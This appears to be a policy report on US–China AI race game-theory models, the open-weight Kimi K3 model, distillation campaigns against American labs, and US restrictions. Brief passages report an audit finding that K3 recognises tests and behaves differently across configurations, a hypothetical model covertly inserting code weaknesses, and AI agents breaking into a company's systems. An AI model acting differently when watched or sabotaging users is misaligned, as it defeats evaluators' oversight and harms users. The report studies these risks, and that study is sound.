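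A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or 0 if the winner takes everything. Both states lose C if superintelligence is uncontrolled, and C can be much larger than 1. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the two states and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a bonus. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time.

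The paper's formulas give the values of C at which the equilibrium changes. In the last row, the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| | Both race if C is below | In between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | Both race or both pause | 8.9 |
| Same, but the loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | Both race or both pause | 5.9 |
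| Same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | Both race or both pause | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but with a front-runner | 1.4 | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | 3.6 |

Between two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, losing control of AI has to be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before each state will pause regardless of what the other does. Anyone who has extinction in mind will probably put the ratio far above that, but a government that imagines a serious industrial accident will not.

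A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses but the laggard races, as American critics of pacing expect China to do. The front-runner accepts this because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and winning without racing avoids the catastrophe. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear American lead could therefore make a mutual pause easier to reach than parity would, but only if China also thinks that losing control would be very harmful.

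The laggard's behaviour depends on how much it fears the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The front-runner row in the table assumes that the loser gets nothing, which gives the laggard the strongest possible reason to gamble.

Two of the paper's labels are misleading. It describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always builds it, and σ measures only how much luck determines which one does. The other label is "pausing". If both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, but later and safely. This is closer to careful pacing than to the moratorium on superintelligence that the paper argues for. A moratorium would remove the prize as well as the danger,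 and the model has no payoff for that outcome.

### Cooperating Against Catastrophe

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

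A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm's capability increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which the firms respond only to their current positions. In one, both firms always race. In the other, firms that are level at the threshold advance at the same speed as the threshold. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, and the leader waits if waiting is worthwhile.

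The possible equilibria depend on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. As a made-up example, suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent a year (α) and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent (β), that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), and that the risk above the threshold is constant. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year.

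If the risk is below 5 per cent, the firms race. When both go from half speed to full speed, their profits grow five percentage points faster, which outweighs the risk to those profits. Both firms prefer racing to pacing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The harm falls on everyone else, and the firms in the model ignore it. Neither firm wants an agreement to slow down, so one would not help, but a law or a large enough liability could.

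If the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. As in the stag hunt, each firm needs to believe that the other will pace too. If the risk is above 10 per cent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A leader that slows to the threshold speed gives up ten points of growth but avoids a larger risk, so it gains for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

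Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advances at 90 per cent of full speed, they fall to 1 and 2 per cent, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up very little. Funding safety research can therefore make pacing easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. But in this model, delaying a slowdown can make it impossible to sustain. If safety is already far behind when the firms consider pacing, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and its existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

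The paper also considers what happens if firms can hide new models until they deploy them. A firm that secretly races for six months, while its rival keeps to half speed, gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The firms can still sustain pacing if secret racing is detected soon enough, because each knows that the other will race once it finds out. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about 17 months if the risk is 5.5 per cent, and more than six years if it is 7 per cent. Secrecy threatens pacing most when the danger only slightly outweighs the profit from haste. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed would shorten the delay.

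### Why the models disagree

Whether a bigger catastrophe deters racing depends on the model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that it can. Suppose that building AGI first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. A country then gains 1.6 by accelerating alone (20 per cent of the difference of 8). If the shared harm from haste is larger than that, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, however large the harm, because one country accelerating is enough to bring the full harm on both (q equals p in the small game). Root (2026), in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding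 cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a country does better by deploying AGI before its rival, because the country suffers the loss whichever of them deploys it. Suppose that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, and causes each country a loss of 100 if it goes wrong. Deploying it first is better than letting the rival do so whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but the country that deploys it expects to lose overall unless the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss is 200, the upper limit rises to 51.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25.

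Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. In RAND's model, countries decide before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. More precisely, a country in Tan's model that holds back gets only what is left after its rival deploys AGI, and there is no outcome in which neither country deploys it. This may be realistic in the last weeks before one side finishes, but it is a strange assumption for a period when the two governments can still talk and each month of delay leaves more time for safety research.

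*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar choice by assuming that states care more about being ahead than about being safe, because domination by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. The paper's pessimistic conclusion, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma that pushes safety down to the lowest viable level, follows almost automatically from that assumption.

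Tan also shows how fear of a catastrophe can speed up a race. Suppose a country thinks that its own AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Going first then cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. This reduces the expected harm by 10 units if a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and by 100 units if it would do 1,000. The worse the country thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to go first. Both countries can believe that their own AGI would be safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Amodei's warning about the safety of Chinese projects could speed up the race in this way, although he uses it to argue for a slower pace.

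One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the loser 49 per cent would eliminate the suicide region. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could also break the promise.

Different kinds of information also have opposite effects in two of the models, which matters because any treaty would require a lot of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information increases the danger. Teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they cannot respond to cheating. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, information helps sustain restraint because firms see what their rivals have been doing and can speed up in return. *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing how close the race is, but not an argument against inspecting whether a country keeps its promises.

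Information about capability isn't always harmful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that it has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them.

Monitoring can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its restraint to be noticed in time. Faster detection usually helps, but if each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, the first improvements in speed can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again.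 If confidence is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If governments behave the same way, a mediocre verification system could do more harm than a poor one.

The models mostly agree that more competitors means more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that adding firms increases both speed and risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The reason is the q − p argument applied to companies. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

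Two of their other results bear on policy towards China. If one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down as well, which contradicts the premise that slowing at home has no effect abroad. When there are only a few competitors, giving each more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because they spend part of the extra on safety. Export controls that deprive a Chinese laboratory of chips could therefore lead it to cut safety work. This is only a possibility, because the model covers firms that face the same policies, while export controls restrict only one side.

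### What the models leave out

All these models treat each country or company as a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, so what helps its government keep power may be bad for the country in the long run. A president with two years left in office may care more about next year's lead than about a catastrophe in ten years. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, such impatience favours racing if the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. A government that wants restraint also has to impose it on several companies, each with its own reasons to race.

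These mathematical models include secrecy only in a mild form. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can hide AI models for a fixed period, until they deploy them. A company has to release its products eventually to make money from them, but an army or intelligence service can use a system for years without announcing it. RAND's model assumes that both countries have the same information.

Most of the models also include only a final prize, for whoever builds AGI or superintelligence. They leave out what a country gains by using today's systems to plan operations or find software flaws. RAND's repeated game comes closest to including these gains, because countries earn returns while they wait for AGI. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, those interim returns count nine times as much as they would in a single round. Abraham and colleagues show that this helps cooperation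 if careful development brings higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. For armies and companies that want the best model available, accelerating alone seems more likely to bring the higher returns, and then a distant AGI would strengthen the temptation to race.

Perhaps the models' most serious omission is disagreement between countries about the size of the risk. The countries in RAND's model share one assessment, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same C for both states. It also argues that governments increasingly see the danger, partly by citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The declaration is weak evidence of the US government's view in 2026, when the president dismisses such warnings.

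In the small game, suppose that q is 10 per cent and that one country puts the loss from a catastrophe at 300 while the other puts it at 100. The more worried country pauses and the other races, each regardless of what its rival does. If q is 7 per cent instead, the more worried country would pause if its rival did, but it knows that its rival will race, so both race. At either value of q, both countries would be willing to pause together if the less worried one raised its estimate above 200. At 10 per cent they would do so without a treaty, because each would then prefer to pause even if the other raced.

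## Kimi K3 and the case for restricting open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, unveiled a near-frontier model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days the company stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them. On 27 July it published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, calls K3 the largest open-weight model so far. Giving away such a model departs from the assumption, in most mathematical models of a race, that each side builds its own capability and keeps it.

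A shortage of chips helps to explain why Chinese laboratories release their models openly. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that American export controls make open release more attractive to them. A company that can't serve all its users can let other companies run the model on their own chips and still sell subscriptions.

### How close K3 came to the frontier

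In Moonshot AI's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is consistent with K3's third place in July on Artificial Analysis's independent index. These models score almost the same on some older tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot reports 93.5 per cent for K3, 92.6 for Fable 5, 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.2 even for GLM-5.2, an older Chinese open-weight model.

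Hacking tests showed much larger differences, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI published jointly on 23 July. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far it got in turning them into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

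In the second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

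The security company Irregular tested its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attacks in a test called CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable, and K3 completed none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest test, which requires original research on real software.

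### The security case for restriction

The first argument is that nobody can recall released weights. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. If someone discovers next year that K3 can help build a weapon, Moonshot can shut down its own service but cannot disable the copies that others have downloaded.

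Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. With K3 they may not need to, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the government tests. Developers also cannot monitor copies that users run privately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to automate much of its hacking and targeted more than 20 organisations. Claude's safeguards did not prevent this, but Anthropic could see the activity and disrupt it. No AI company would have seen the activity if the group had run K3 on its own servers.

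Another worry is that the developer has deliberately built flaws or political slant into the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that an open-weight model's training data and history can remain opaque. A model could, for example, write sound code for most users but insert weaknesses for a few. Nobody has shown that K3 does this. The evidence of political slant in Chinese models is stronger, although it concerns another company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

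Defenders of open models reply that users can run the weights locally and inspect them. This largely answers Landay's further worry that a model might "phone home" with a user's data. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data anywhere by themselves, and a company can block the software that runs them from the internet. Moonshot's subscription service is a greater risk to confidentiality. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. The requests included passwords from large Chinese companies and surveillance data from a user who Anthropic thinks probably has links to the Chinese military.

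Inspection is less help against hidden behaviour, since researchers can learn very little by reading trillions of numbers. They have to test the model instead, and a private copy at least guarantees that they are testing Kimi and not Claude. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In an independent audit, Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised tests, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour varied several-fold between two configurations. These findings make a good test result less reassuring, though they aren't evidence of sabotage.

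The fourth argument is that American companies that build their products on Kimi would depend on a supplier in a rival country. Beijing could tell Moonshot to stop publishing new versions, or to publish worse ones abroad. But the companies would still have the old version. Anthropic's customers were in a weaker position in June, when they lost Fable altogether. Dependence on an open-weight model is a serious problem mainly for users who always need the newest version and have no good alternative.

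The last argument is that open release shortens the time a lead would otherwise provide to prepare for dangerous abilities. When only a few closed models have such an ability, their developers can study it and defenders can repair vulnerable software before the ability spreads. Anzen Research calls this period the "adaptation buffer". Open release also limits what pacing can achieve. If American laboratories slow down to study a dangerous ability and a Chinese company publishes a model with the same ability six months later, the laboratories will have had only those six months, even if they had planned to take longer.

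### Using Chinese models and releasing American ones

Restricting the use of Chinese models and restricting the release of American ones are separate policies, and the five arguments support them unequally.

| Argument | For limiting the use of Chinese models | For limiting the release of American weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | Weak, because the copies remain | Strong |
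| Users can remove safeguards | Weak, because criminals will ignore the limit | Strong |
| The developer may have hidden something | Strong for government and critical systems | None |
| Users come to depend on a rival | Moderate | None, since American models offer an alternative |
| Release uses up the lead | None | Strong for models better than China's |

The last row depends on who is ahead. When Moonshot published K3, criminals and smaller countries gained a lot, but the Chinese state gained little because a Chinese company already had the model. If an American laboratory published its best model, China would gain too. An American open-weight model weaker than K3 adds much less danger, because anyone who wants to misuse one can already download a better one.

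By the summer of 2026, the American government had set up a review of new frontier models, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the review exempts open ones. An executive at a company briefed on the policy told the newspaper that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The executive has a point, and open models are more dangerous in one respect, since it is too late to find a problem after they are released. But the government cannot make Moonshot submit to a review, so including open models would have delayed only the American ones.

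### How distillation shortens a lead

Distillation works even if a company keeps its model's weights private, because the copier needs only the model's answers. The stronger model, the teacher, can also grade the attempts of the copier's model, the student, and these grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Copiers particularly want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because learning to reason improves the student on many other tasks.

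Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a good instruction-following model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started with a finished Llama model and the $600 covered only the last step, teaching it with answers from an OpenAI model.

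Distillation also limits how much American laboratories can extend their lead by working faster. Suppose that Chinese companies could fully copy any American model within five months of its release. The gap between released models would then never exceed five months, whether American laboratories worked at full speed or half speed. Working faster would only increase the amount of progress made in those five months. Real copying is less complete, so faster research can still widen the gap somewhat.

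Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that the Pentagon loses its advantage in the same way. The armed forces build many of their systems on commercial models. They can run these models on classified networks, where foreign rivals cannot reach them, but the developers sell much the same models to the public. A rival can distil the public version before the Pentagon has finished building the model into its systems.

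Elbaum proposes that defence officials work inside the laboratories and, when they see an important advance coming, negotiate a period of exclusive military use before the public release. The government would pay the company for the lost sales. Although copying could begin as soon as the period ended, Elbaum argues that the Pentagon would already be using the next model by the time a rival had copied the last one, because laboratories release a new generation every four to six months.

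This argument treats rivalry as a reason to hold models back, the opposite of Mark Zuckerberg's warning against even a month's delay. One drawback is that hospitals, banks and other civilian users would have to wait for a model that could help them find weaknesses in their own systems.

### The campaigns that American laboratories alleged

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic, which published the most detailed account, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

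Anthropic identified them from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

On 10 June Anthropic sent two senators a letter accusing Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges in a little over six weeks. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and it published totals for five. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives approximate daily averages.

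| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models so that it could collect such records.

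Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against them, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Still, the accusations are specific, and it has described several independent kinds of evidence. It is much harder to say how much the copying helped. The totals count requests, which may or may not have improved a model, although Anthropic says fewer exchanges produced significant gains in its own experiments. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

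Anthropic has responded by tracing groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, blocking requests that look like distillation and checking the identity of suspicious customers. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said in October that its newer measures had cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent.

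When one company defends its model well, copiers can switch to other models. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's top model.

Uren doubts that the United States can stop the trade. Chinese students, professors and programmers also want American models, and resellers offer them access at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, a discount funded partly by selling records of customers' conversations to AI developers. The resellers would stay in business even if no laboratory ran a campaign of its own. Uren wrote in July, before Anthropic's newest measures, which should make the records less useful for training but do not reduce the demand for cheap access.

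### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of these chips in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with him, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training.

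Anthropic's September account supports the general charge of distillation, but it identifies the Opus models as Moonshot's main target. Fable can hardly have been the main source of K3, because Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, disabled it three days later and restored it around the beginning of July, about two weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Copying Fable could at most have helped with the last stages of training.

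Copying of any kind explains only part of K3's quality. A teacher model's answers do not show how to design a model with 2.8 trillion parameters or how to keep thousands of chips working together while training it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a design that divides the model into 896 specialised parts and uses only 16 for each piece of text, so that about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's tests, which would be surprising if it had only imitated Opus models. If Kratsios is right about the chips, some of K3's quality also came from computing power.

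Elbaum infers from the American lead in compute that distillation accounts for much of China's progress, reasoning that Chinese laboratories have too little compute to discover everything themselves. He concedes that distillation's exact share would be hard to measure. But better algorithms and smuggled or rented chips would also help explain how Chinese laboratories keep up.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because a model that refuses to help with attacks provides few examples to copy, and Zhipu had that problem with Fable. If distillation is the cause, safeguards at American companies also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models. However, Anthropic warns that copying general reasoning can improve a model's hacking and biological abilities even when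 the copied material includes little about either subject.

If Moonshot did much of the work itself, better defences against distillation would slow China without stopping it. American laboratories that chose to develop AI more slowly would then still have a capable competitor.

### What Washington considered and what it did

A White House memo in April promised to share information about distillation with American companies, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had promised only to explore penalties.

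The strongest measure under discussion was the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign organisations that Americans may supply only with a licence. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology. The effect on K3 is less clear, because anyone can download the model without dealing with Moonshot.

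After K3's announcement, officials considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, describes regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. A warning is easy for the government to issue and leaves the decision to companies, which could keep using K3 for harmless work while keeping it away from sensitive systems.

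The clearest action against a Chinese developer was a Department of Homeland Security order barring civilian federal agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products. The department issued the order in late July but made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It does not apply to private companies or to Moonshot. China's commerce ministry nevertheless accused Washington of ignoring the consensus between the two presidents and threatened to take "all necessary measures" if the ban did substantive harm, Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*.

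In November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries. It addresses the route that Kratsios described, but it came nearly four months after Moonshot published K3.

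Congress was considering wider bans on government use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by Moonshot, Alibaba and eight other named developers, or models substantially derived from them. An American company that fine-tuned K3 could therefore lose its military customers. The bans would be hard to enforce because a developer can distil K3 without leaving an obvious trace in the new model.

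Zhou found that as of mid-October neither proposal was law, and that Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or banned such models from the commercial market. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

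### What a ban would leave in place

*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary published the day after the weights were released, argues that an American ban would not reduce the danger of cyberattacks, because everyone outside the United States could still use the model. A ban would also deny American researchers a model that their foreign colleagues could study, and it might harm talks with Beijing on AI safety. The commentary's argument is strong against a ban meant to stop attackers but much weaker against a ban on government use, which can keep possible hidden weaknesses out of government systems even if the rest of the world keeps the model.

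Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to the same commentary. A defender with its own copy of a model does not have to worry that the supplier will refuse requests that look like hacking or suspend its account during an attack. It can also examine malicious code without sending confidential files to another company.

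Attackers get the same benefits, so the net effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of them. A company with a security team can use K3 to find and fix its own weaknesses. A small firm without one gains little from K3 and may become easier for criminals with a copy to attack. If the United States banned K3, the security team would lose access to it, but criminals abroad would still have it.

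## Whether restricting Chinese models would shield American AI companies

A ban that fails to stop attackers might still help American AI companies by removing some of their cheapest competitors. Dean Ball started an argument about this on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. Ball works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI policy. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, he praised K3, doubted that distillation explained its performance, and said he might personally accept the risk of open models at that level. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending on chips and data centres).

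Ball then guessed that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. It could have every agency warn about possible back doors in the models until regulated companies such as banks decided that they were not worth the trouble. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He expected officials to avoid scaring the big cloud companies out of hosting Chinese models, since start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

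Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, described vague warnings about Chinese models as protection without a vote or a price. A tariff has a published rate and a legal basis, so importers know what they pay and voters know whom to blame. A vague warning also raises the cost of using the foreign product, but nobody votes on it or can say how much it adds. Manidis cited the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, in which the justices ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

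Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a proposal, and he withdrew part of his claim about investment. His original wording mostly supports calling it a prediction, since he wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume". But he also called the warnings the administration's "best strategy", so Manidis had some reason to read the passage as advice.

The legal comparison is loose, because Truman seized property, whereas a company can ignore a warning, and regulators are entitled to advise the companies they supervise. The comparison fits better if an agency has no real evidence and issues the warning to help American suppliers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) makes a similar objection without the constitutional law. Under trade law, a government must show underpricing and harm to a domestic industry before it can act against goods sold too cheaply. Spreading "regulatory risk" would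 let the government protect the industry without showing either.

### The start-ups' letter

Almost 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked the administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios through a new group, the Little Tech Association. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their view that American leadership requires "world-leading American open-weight models" as well as continued access to existing open models. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports their argument that a ban would not stop the models from spreading and would leave a few very large companies in control of the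 market. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". This is a guess, but it is plausible for some companies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型* (2026), describes Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees whose monthly bill for AI models had exceeded its payroll. Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek in June and cut the cost of running its models by about 95 per cent, so switching back would multiply its current bill by about 20. Coinbase, a listed cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending almost in half, but it would presumably survive switching back.

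Larger companies, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Palantir, signed a different letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, points out that the letter never mentions China. He fears that free Chinese models could make America's largest AI companies less competitive and hurt the economic growth that depends on them. Many of the signatories gain when models are cheap. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added its name to the version on Microsoft's website. The Next Web, however, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies pushing hardest for curbs on Chinese models. A company can hold both positions because the letter endorses open weights in general.

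### How much American companies use Chinese models

The available measures of American companies' use of Chinese models differ more than tenfold, mainly because they count different things. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, gives the Chinese share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payment records from its business customers to count companies that pay for a platform serving open models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* draws on a September survey of almost 400 American executives.

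| What is counted | Date in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | February to July | 30 to 46% Chinese |
| American enterprises' tokens | September | 19% open-weight |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for a model-serving platform | June | 5.8% |
| American enterprises' spending on models | September | 4% open-weight |

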